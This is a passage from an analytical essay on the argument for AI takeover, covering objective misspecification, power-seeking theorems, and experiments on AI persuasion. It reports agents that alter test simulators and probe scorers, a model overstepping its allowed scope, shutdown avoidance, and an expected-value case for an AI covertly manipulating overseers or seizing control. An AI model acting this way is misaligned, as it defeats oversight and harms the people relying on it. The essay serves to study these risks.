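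In one example, a coding agent runs the software of an electricity grid and earns more reward when there are fewer outages. Most outages happen because safety equipment shuts down part of the grid when a reading looks dangerous. The agent therefore makes the equipment less sensitive, and it alters the simulator that tests its code so that the tests still pass. Outages become less frequent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The agent's developers could forbid these tricks once they knew about them, but there may be too many others to list in advance.

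In the mathematical model, a designer has preferences that are too complicated to write down. The system receives an imperfect version of them, learns how its environment works, and chooses the plan that scores best on that version. Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. An untrained robot would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a random objective would rearrange the world in a way hardly anyone would want. They call a result catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold between the two.

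Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the designer's preferences that an objective must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information needed ≥ (1 / A) × D

Each outcome has an average chance that a capable system could bring it about if it tried, and A is the highest of these chances. D measures how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be achievable, so the objective has to identify a long list of safe ones. If A is one in a million, the list needs roughly a million entries.

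In a simplified version of the model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose that one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the system must reach a safe one at least half the time. Then, using logarithms to base 2,

D = 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.001) + 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.999) ≈ 4 bits

If A is one in a billion, the designer must supply at least 4 billion bits, or about half a gigabyte. Large language models learn from far more text than that, although much of it has little to do with what people want. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that identifying a single safe outcome might take terabytes, because an outcome includes everything the system will observe, and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. Nobody has measured the quantities that determine whether the requirement is impossible to meet or merely large.

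The theorem also assumes that nobody can infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another. Real preferences are far more structured, so anyone who learns that we dislike blackouts in Paris can guess that we dislike them in Lyon. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to systems that can generalise within a group of similar outcomes but not from one group to another. They argue that this would make little difference to the coding agent. If AI systems are good at inferring what people want in new situations, as chatbots already seem to be in many everyday ones, the theorem may greatly overstate how much a designer has to specify.

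Just as importantly, the theorem assumes that the objective stays fixed and that the system pursues it as well as possible. Many AI systems stop learning before release, and Marklund and colleagues note that such systems are not explicitly maximising an objective when people use them. Grace's imagined AI, which runs Walmart as a good manager would, is not a maximiser either. The theorem shows that a perfect maximiser would be dangerous under certain conditions, but it does not show that companies will build one.

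Marklund and colleagues also prove that an imperfect objective can do some good if the system does not pursue it too hard. Developers already limit how hard a system pursues its objective, for example by stopping training early or keeping a model's behaviour close to what it was before. They could also update the objective as the system learns more about what people want. Both approaches offer some hope, but limiting a system's abilities makes it less useful, and a competitor may not accept the same limit.

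### What happened in 2026

METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face and concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Knowing this could also help them in other tests, so the finding fits a general aim of scoring well. It also fits a very reckless attempt to find out what one unclear task required.

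OpenAI then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope of what it was allowed to do. That is evidence of misalignment, but it reveals little about what the model was aiming at. The model may have overstepped to pursue a goal that conflicted with its developers' goals, or just to finish its assigned task faster. The decision to shelve the release also supports those who expect testing to catch problems before release.

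Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in its Claude Opus 5.5 model as low. This is some evidence that a company can build a very capable model without serious conflict, but Anthropic was judging its own product, and a model could be low-risk because its goals are harmless or because it can't do much damage. The next model could also be different.

Anthropic's automated researchers, AI systems that carry out research themselves, also mitigated ten failures targeted in their work. If AI can help to fix bad behaviour, safety research may be able to keep up with rising capabilities. But somebody has to identify a failure before anyone can work on it. In the example of the 100 conversations, fixing the 5 in which flattery worked would not show whether the system still aims to win approval.

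### Lasting goals or local shortcuts

These incidents could come from lasting goals or from local shortcuts. A student who copies one answer because the exam is badly supervised has taken a shortcut. A second student, who also befriends the examiner and chooses courses that are easy to cheat in, is pursuing high marks by any available means. Only the second student has a goal in the sense used here. We can tell the two cases apart by varying the circumstances and seeing what stays the same.

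For agents like those in the Hugging Face incident, researchers could change the test in several ways:

| Change to the test | If the behaviour is a local shortcut | If the system has a lasting goal of scoring well |
|---|---|---|
| Block the shortcut | It goes back to the task | It looks for another way to raise its score |
| Give it an unfamiliar task with a different scorer | The behaviour rarely returns | It finds a new trick that suits the new scorer |
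| Remove the score and tell it so | The behaviour stops | It searches for a hidden score or puts in less effort |
| Divide the work into separate sessions and let it leave notes | The notes are about the task | The notes prepare for higher scores later |

No single result would settle whether an agent has a lasting goal. An agent might try another way round a blocked shortcut only because its training rewarded persistence. But if the same agent switched from one trick to another across many unrelated tasks, and gave up an easy reward now for a larger one later, a lasting goal would be the better explanation. Mixed results are also likely, because a system might pursue high scores consistently in programming but hardly at all in conversation.

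The hardest problem is that a system with a lasting goal may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Researchers would have to make tests look like ordinary use and compare the results with evidence about what happens inside the model. This takes time, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that competition between the United States and China could lead developers to neglect safety. A company in a hurry may fix the shortcut it caught the model taking, then release the model without checking whether a lasting goal caused it.

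## Does a conflict of goals give an AI a reason to seek power?

A system that cared only about high scores would have a goal that conflicts with ours, but it might pursue that goal entirely within its tests and accept retraining whenever its developers chose. According to premise 3, the conflict gives such a system reason to gain control and resist correction. The usual defence of this premise is instrumental convergence, the idea that the same means are useful for very different goals.

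### How strong a claim the argument needs

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI system with a harmless goal could still do harm, because any sufficiently advanced system would have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His example was a chess-playing robot that would resist being turned off, because it can't win games while off, and would try to acquire resources regardless of the danger to people. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the robot the goal of winning as many games as possible against good players, so no number of wins is enough.

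In 2012 Bostrom listed five things that would help with a wide range of final goals: survival, keeping the same final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares such agents to drivers, who have different destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel.

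People who appeal to instrumental convergence may have any of three claims in mind:

- Usefulness: power would sometimes help an agent to achieve its goal.
- Options: for most goals, the best course of action keeps more options open.
- Disempowerment: for most goals, the best course of action is to take control away from humanity for good.

It is hard to deny that power would be useful for many goals, but we can infer little from this about what an agent will do. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him too, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth.

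Premise 3 depends on something close to the disempowerment claim, because a system that would like more computing time but gives up when someone refuses does not threaten human control. The claim only has to be true of the conflicting goals that capable systems actually have, not of most conceivable goals.

### A model with four outcomes

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going left leads to a single outcome, which we can think of as shutdown. Going right leads to a junction where the agent can choose among three others. We know nothing about its goal, so we treat the value it places on each outcome as an independent random draw from the same distribution.

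Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to be the one the agent likes best. Three of them lie beyond the junction, so the chance that the best one is there is 3/4. With 99 outcomes beyond the junction, the chance is 99/100. In general, for n outcomes,

chance that the agent prefers to go right = n / (n + 1)

In the simplest form of the options claim, the agent goes right because its favourite outcome is probably there. It does not need to enjoy having options or fear shutdown.

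In this version, going right costs nothing and always works. Now suppose that the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that an attempt to reach the junction succeeds with probability q. If it fails, the agent gets 0. Going right is then worth q times the value of the best outcome beyond the junction, which averages n / (n + 1). Because the value of the left-hand outcome is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the chance that it is lower than this is

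chance that the agent prefers to go right = q × n / (n + 1)

| Chance that the attempt succeeds | Agents that go right, 3 outcomes | Agents that go right, 99 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 99% |
| 80% | 60% | 79% |
| 50% | 38% | 50% |
| 20% | 15% | 20% |

If the attempt is as likely to fail as to succeed, no number of extra options will make most agents try it. So having many options is a strong reason to go right only when getting there is fairly safe.

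### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a much more general version of the result for 99 or 3 outcomes in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). Their agent moves around a finite set of states and receives a reward in each one. The reward function, which sets these rewards, represents the agent's goal. Later rewards count for less, according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing moves that earns as much discounted reward as possible.

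They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it for a state s by averaging over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most total reward the agent could get from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent had no control over where it started. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

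In their main example, an agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms, and it can never come back. One room has two states, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent's power when shut down is 1/2, the average of a single draw. Its power in that room is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

Turner and colleagues define what "most" goals favour by considering every way of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. Suppose one part of the environment contains a copy of another part's options, and perhaps some more. They prove that at least as many shuffles favour entering the first part as favour entering the second. Shutdown allows the agent to do only one thing for ever, so avoiding it tends to be optimal.

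Turner and Tadepalli later strengthened the result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In one small environment, they raised the lower bound on the share of shuffles that favour avoiding shutdown from half to three quarters. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

The theorems in the original paper are correct, but they assume that agents behave optimally, whereas real systems learn imperfect habits from training. This limits what we can learn from the theorems about real systems. Later work has partly relaxed the assumption. Krakovna and Kramar argued in 2023 that an agent that learns some goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation, though this was also a theoretical result.

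The other assumption, that training could have produced the shuffled goals about as easily as the original, is more of a problem. Without it, we can't use the count of shuffles to predict how a real system will probably behave. A developer who rewards a system for stopping on request makes some of those goals far more likely than others. Belrose and Pope made the same criticism of counting possible goals.

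Avoiding shutdown also falls far short of disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents which care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Gallow: random desires give only biases

Gallow grants that a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, might have desires drawn at random from all possible desires. If she faces a single choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. When she has more actions or a series of choices, he finds three biases in what she is likely to choose.

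The agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. An action with one predictable result could be very good or very bad from the agent's point of view, while an action with many possible results will usually average out to something in between. The predictable action is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. In an illustration with three actions, the chances of each being chosen are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

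Sia also tends to preserve her desires. If she keeps them, she can later pick whichever of two outcomes she likes better, whereas if she changes them, her new desires will determine which one she gets. Changing them is like choosing a single outcome over a junction that leads to two, so if the outcomes' values are independent draws from the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

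Finally, she favours actions that allow more choices later. Suppose she is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when she takes one. She will probably wait on the first day, since only one of the many prizes is available then.

But having more choices later is different from staying alive. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. If she sticks to her plans, she will probably play, because most of the possible plans begin that way. Killing everyone might also leave her with fewer choices, since other people often force us to make decisions. In a reply to a reader, Gallow added that there is a bias towards plans that involve seeking power, because there are more of them, and a bias against them, because their results are less predictable. He had no idea which bias would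 be stronger.

He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that most of Gallow's analysis concerns single decisions, while an AI would seek power in order to use it later. They think his claims about series of decisions do not contradict instrumental convergence. Gallow also assumes, unrealistically, that how much Sia values one possible world is unrelated to how much she values another. An agent that wants to cure diseases would value many similar worlds for the same reason, and money or laboratories could help it reach any of them. Real goals may therefore favour resources more than random desires do. However, accepting this reply means giving up the attempt to predict an agent's behaviour without knowing anything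 about its goal.

### Thorstad: neither the informal case nor the theorems are enough

Besides the theorems, Thorstad examines the informal case for the disempowerment claim, which is that developers will build misaligned systems and that these systems will seek power to a catastrophic degree. He replies that misalignment can be trivial. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would hardly overthrow humanity as a result. To support the argument, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighed the harm.

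He doubts that training will produce such extreme errors in systems that understand morality. He asked GPT-4o to imagine curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained why. This shows that a model can recognise a monstrous plan, but it is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do, because a system may understand morality without caring about it, and a model loses nothing by refusing a plan in conversation.

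Thorstad objects that the theorems mainly support a claim about shutdown. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why we could not stop an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity, but it does not show that an AI would try. Thorstad also objects that "power" in the theorems just means a good position from which to achieve one's goals, which is equally useful to an agent that wants to help people or save the whales.

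His second objection imagines Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter instead of shutting down. There it counts sheep in many different ways and can never leave. In the small model, this would put 99 outcomes on the left and leave three on the right, so by the same counting, the best outcome is on the left with probability 99/102, or about 97%. If the theorems predict what real agents will do, we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. But a clever agent might see that all this sheep-counting is much the same as shutdown, in which case counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

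Proponents can answer that a world with a cure for cancer really differs from a world without one, whereas two ways of counting sheep differ only in name. But they can't say which differences matter without knowing something about the agent's goal. Dreamland therefore seriously weakens the idea that we can predict power-seeking without such knowledge.

Thorstad's last objection is that how an agent would act if its values were shuffled is little evidence of how it will act with the values it has. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If someone swapped these numbers, he would rob her, but he doesn't have his values by accident. Adding blackmail and murder to his list of options would make most shuffles favour a crime, but it wouldn't make him any more dangerous. The same might be true of an AI that learned its values from reasonably good training. Premise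 2 leaves open how good that training has to be.

### When absolute power is within reach

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to find what is true in the options claim. He assumes that an agent always chooses the action with the highest expected value, but makes very few assumptions about its goal. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for different outcomes.

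He proves that if one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get there. Survival and free information roughly fit this description, because an agent that has them can usually still do whatever it could have done without them.

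Most real choices involve giving something up, though, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose. In one of his examples, an agent can either rule out one outcome or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten possible outcomes, the two kinds of power work out as follows:

| The agent's goal | Chance of success if it rules out one outcome | Chance of success if it boosts one outcome |
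|---|---|---|
| Avoid one terrible outcome | 100% | 92% |
| Achieve one wonderful outcome | 11% | 25% |

Which kind of power is greater for an agent depends on how easy it is to please. An agent that is easy to please wants protection from disaster, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of its favourite result.

Tarsney's results are more worrying for an agent that could gain almost absolute power, meaning that it could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find this tempting unless they already had very good prospects or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. If many powerful agents kept each other in check, as people and countries do now, the temptation would be much less useful for predicting what they would do.

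He also points out that one agent's power does not always reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each will accept whatever anyone else suggests, each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. Under premise 2, the AI's goal conflicts with ours, which makes premise 3 more plausible for that AI than for agents in general.

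### An incentive against human override

Gallow and Thorstad both criticise attempts to infer what an AI would do from a collection of possible goals. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, avoids this criticism by considering one agent whose goal is already settled. People can override the agent, but it sees no benefit in being overridden. It does not think that they know better what its goal should be, or that they might correct its mistakes.

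The possibility of an override lowers the expected value of such an agent's plan. If the plan is worth 100 when nobody interferes and 40 when somebody does, a 10% chance of an override reduces its expected value from 100 to 94. Removing that chance would be worth 6 to the agent. The argument doesn't depend on these figures and applies to any settled goal that an override would set back.

Clark's most important point for manipulation is that an agent that wants people to be well off would have no reason to kill them, but could still try to make them less likely to use their veto. A very small group may also hold that veto. If 100 people out of eight billion can stop the system, making all 100 worse off hardly affects total human welfare. An agent that added up everybody's welfare might therefore accept harming its overseers to carry out its plan.

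This is a good reply to the assumption that a benevolent goal makes an AI safe, but it does not establish the disempowerment claim. Clark says the agent could respond to the veto by removing people, complying with them, making itself indispensable or influencing them, but his argument does not settle which it would choose. An agent could also make an override less likely by doing excellent work and answering questions honestly. He concedes that we cannot predict behaviour from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

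The argument also relies heavily on the assumption that the agent sees no value in being corrected. People who know they make mistakes often want someone to check their work, and Clark accepts that an agent uncertain about its own goal may prefer to defer to people. He also says that nobody has settled how common agents with fixed goals will be.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* questions whether a rational agent has to protect its goal at all. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to pursue a goal it has. This may be right about what rationality requires, but a system that judges the future by its present goal will count a change of goal as a loss before it happens, and that could be enough to make it resist the change.

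### Limited goals and the price of conflict

Not every goal gives an AI a reason to seek unlimited power. In one of Gallow's examples, an AI called Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and building up resources would delay the delivery. Discounting future rewards has a similar effect in Turner and colleagues' model. An agent that cares only about the next step goes wherever the next reward is higher, and has no reason to prefer a room that offers more options later.

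Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that we cannot assess instrumental convergence without saying what it means to promote a goal. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, the account he favours compares extreme power with moderate power rather than with none, and extreme power generally has no advantage over moderate power. For example, a shop that already has enough delivery vans gains nothing from owning every van in the country.

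Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that many useful goals are open-ended, such as "maximise pleasure", which has no natural limit, unlike "have fun tonight". They expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. They add that even a small reduction in the risk of being destroyed could be valuable to an AI, and that a system far superior to us could take control with little effort. They also argue that any system that can plan could notice that power is useful, even if it is not a perfect maximiser.

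Whether control would be cheap depends partly on what an AI could get by cooperating. Suppose that complete control is worth 1 to it, cooperation with people is worth c, and a failed attempt to take control leaves it with f. If q is the chance of success, the attempt is worthwhile when

q + (1 − q) × f > c

If people let the AI achieve 60% of what it wants, and would shut it down after a failed attempt, c is 0.6 and f is 0, so the AI needs a better than 60% chance of success. If a failed attempt would only lead to restrictions that left it with half of what it wanted, it would break even with a 20% chance. If nobody would notice a failed attempt, so that the AI could go back to cooperating as before, any chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile.

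This makes premise 3 depend on premise 5. An open attempt to seize power is very risky for an AI that is not already much stronger than humanity. The AI may lose little by influencing people covertly, even if it fails, so it could have good reason to manipulate people long before it had any reason to fight them. Better detection would catch such attempts and also make them less attractive.

Risk aversion usually strengthens the case for cooperation. Suppose an AI can get 70 for certain by cooperating, or seek control with an 80% chance of getting 100 and a 20% chance of getting nothing. The gamble is worth 80 on average, so a risk-neutral AI takes it. An AI that values each outcome by its square root gets about 8.4 from cooperating and only 8 from the gamble, so it cooperates. But if cooperation is itself risky, perhaps because the developers plan to replace the AI next year, risk aversion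 could lead it to seek control.

### What would change people's minds

Thorstad's objection would be harder to defend if systems with many different goals all started collecting access, money or computing power that their tasks did not require. The evidence against it would be stronger if they kept these resources after finishing the task, gave up some reward to avoid correction, and behaved this way more often as they became more capable. A single system avoiding shutdown in a test designed to encourage that behavior would be much weaker evidence.

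Proponents should become less confident if systems that can plan over months keep turning down power they could easily take and accept correction even when it sets back their goals. As with tests for lasting goals, this behavior would count as evidence only if the systems had no sign that anyone was watching and evidence about their internal workings supported the same conclusion. Clark lists findings that would count against his argument, but thinks researchers can test for only one of them with today's methods.

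Some evidence favours the proponents. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites an experiment in which language models fine-tuned to maximise the reward in a game took the most power-seeking actions. Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, said that the agents had worked hard to improve their internet access because they thought it might be generally useful, which is close to what Omohundro predicted. Some of the agents also sacrificed their own working environments to pass information to others, which suggests that they valued the group's success more than their own survival. Neither case shows agents trying to disempower humanity.

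Later evidence may be harder to interpret because, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns, training that penalises visible power-seeking could teach a system to seek power discreetly. Karnofsky had the same worry about deception.

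## How far can AI change what people believe and do?

An AI system that loses little when it fails to influence people has reason to keep trying, but it gains nothing unless people change their minds. Premise 4 is that AI can change what people believe and do enough to matter. Researchers can already test much of this premise by having AI models and people compete to persuade strangers. The researchers choose what the models argue for, so these experiments measure how well AI persuades, not whether it would try to manipulate anyone unprompted.

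### A contest with expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, preregistered all four experiments, recording its plans before collecting any data.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). The participant then exchanged text messages with a randomly assigned persuader, either a human or an AI, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. Half of the conversations lasted at least 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

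Some of the human persuaders were ordinary survey-takers, and others had done best in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The third experiment included 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

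| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI moved people by about 13 points, more than 1.5 times as far as the debaters did. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments. The most persuasive of them moved people by 9.9 points, well below the AI average.

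A point here is a shift in the average rating on the 100-point scale, not one person in a hundred changing sides. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved by 13, or that 13 people in a hundred went from 0 to 100 while the rest stayed where they were. Someone who moves from 20 to 33 still opposes the proposal. Among people who opposed their proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. These figures include both large and small changes of mind, because someone who starts just below the middle of the scale can cross it by moving slightly.

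People can change a rating without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment used money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. They first talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, a lead of 14.7 pence. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who did gave more on average. The size of the lead is less certain than its direction, since Jack Clark, in *Import AI 462*, quoted a lead of 10.8 pence from an earlier version of the paper.

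### Why AI won

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while a human debater wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half.

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed somebody's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but they became only slightly more persuasive, by an amount that could easily be chance. The AI was still more persuasive, by 4.1 points.

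When the researchers also made the AI write messages as short as the debaters' and wait as long before sending them, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The plausible range for the difference ran from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's.

Slowing the AI down also cut the number of fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. This is strong evidence that information matters, but it doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, because the researchers never varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. A long list of facts may persuade because each fact adds a little, because one of them happens to suit the reader, or just because it makes the case look strong.

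An earlier and larger set of experiments supports the same conclusion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They told the models to use one of eight strategies, and giving facts and evidence worked best. Models told to appeal to the other person's moral values were less persuasive than models told only to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the other person added less than half a point on average.

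Bigger models were more persuasive, but the gain was modest. The researchers estimated that training with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training. A cheap technique also made weak models much more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change minds, then had a small open model write at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. Persuasive AI may therefore be available to people who cannot afford to build a leading model.

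The models won by using a familiar method, giving reasons, much faster than a person can, rather than by finding unforeseen strategies as Go-playing AI did. This suggests that their lead may shrink outside text. Reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, so in a spoken conversation an AI could not deliver many more claims than a well-prepared human.

Readers were also poor judges of whether the claims were true. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to how strongly readers felt the persuader had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). False claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones.

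In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made a model more persuasive usually made it less accurate. When they told a newer version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims were probably a side effect rather than the source of the persuasion, because when the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An AI that supplies evidence quickly may run out of true claims and continue with false ones, and the reader's response would not discourage this.

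### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the participants in their expert study to answer again. About two thirds of those from the three policy experiments did, typically ten months after their conversations. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after theirs. By then, most of the persuaders' effect had disappeared.

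| Measure, in points | Right after the conversation | Months later | Plausible range months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on policy views | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders' effect on policy views | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's lead over canvassers in donations | 14.7 | 1.4 | −2.2 to 5.0 |

At the follow-up, AI's effect on policy views had shrunk by about six sevenths, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. AI's effect was still larger, but only by 1.5 points. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the new donation. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, so its results warrant a little more caution than the original ones.

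AI's persuasive effect may fall steeply in the first weeks and more slowly afterwards. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, whereas only 14% of AI's effect remained in the 2026 follow-up. The models and many of the issues differed, so the two figures suggest this pattern but are not points on a single curve.

The small effect that remained suggests that participants had not changed their ratings only to please the researchers, since they would then have had little reason to give similar answers ten months later. A shift of 1.9 points from 15 minutes of text would also be a respectable result for a political campaign, as many campaigns have no measurable effect.

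Even so, the decay makes some of the larger conclusions look premature. Clark, writing before the follow-up, argued that "if AI can out-persuade us, those who control AI can change society". On this evidence, a single conversation would change society only slightly and briefly. To keep people persuaded, an AI would probably have to keep talking to them, as Beth Barnes's imagined companion would. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or whether people would tire of them, because these experiments did not test it.

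The fading of persuasion's effects matters much less when the persuader needs only one decision. Save the Children kept the money even though the donors' generosity did not last. An official who signs a ten-year contract may regret it days later, but the contract remains in force. How far AI can influence people therefore depends on what it needs from them. A belief that lasts ten months lasts far longer than most irreversible decisions require.

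### Persuading people of false answers

To test whether AI can lead people into error, researchers need questions with right answers, because people who change their minds about a policy have not necessarily made a mistake.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a ten-question quiz and paid them for correct answers. Each question had two answers, and a persuader, either a human or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong one. The human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might give unhelpful advice.

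People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. The other groups did as follows:

| The persuader argued for | Correct answers with a human persuader | Correct answers with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 78% | 82% |
| The wrong answer | 62% | 55% |

When Claude argued for wrong answers, quiz takers got about 15 fewer questions right in every hundred, roughly twice the drop that human persuaders caused. Every wrong answer reduced what the quiz takers earned. They still got more than half of these questions right, so Claude often failed to mislead them.

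Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on. It led the human persuaders by about 13 points on the first question, and the lead shrank by roughly a point with each further question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After people had stayed confident of a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its advice 60% of the time instead of 73%. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no reliable overall lead over humans, though it was better than they were at promoting wrong answers. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones might be more persuasive.

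In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to ignore a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser, which was GPT-4.5 in the first three of the four experiments. The adviser was right about all of the first four questions for some participants and wrong about all four for others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants were told the correct answer after each conversation.

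The table shows the share of people who adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question. In the first two rows, they had felt unsure about this question, and the adviser's answer was right for about half of them. In the last two rows, they had been right and very confident, so the adviser's answer was always wrong.

| Fifth question | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
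|---|---|---|
| Unsure, saw correct answers | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, did not see them | 90% | 89% |
| Right and confident, saw correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Right and confident, did not see them | 38% | 48% |

People who saw the correct answers learned to trust the bad adviser less. People who did not see them trusted both advisers about equally, and the difference between 38% and 48% in the last row could be due to chance. Outside a laboratory, people often learn the correct answer late or never. For example, someone who follows an AI's career advice may not find out for years whether it was good, and may never know what would have happened otherwise.

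Being confidently right gave people some protection, but rating themselves as experts in the subject did not. Across Jones and colleagues' combined experiments, when people were 50% confident of their first answer, the AI succeeded hardly more often arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. When they were 90% confident, it succeeded about 17 percentage points more often arguing for the truth. But people often ask an AI for help because they are unsure. People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right, as participants were wrong in 45% of the cases where they felt at least 90% sure.

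The success rates in this study are far higher than in the quiz and probably overstate how easily people can be misled in daily life. Jones and colleagues deliberately chose puzzling questions, on which people did no better than chance. They paid nothing for correct answers, and they measured beliefs immediately after a conversation of at most five minutes. A student with no stake in whether a shrunken Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball may change her mind more readily than a nurse checking a dose.

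### Are people hard to fool?

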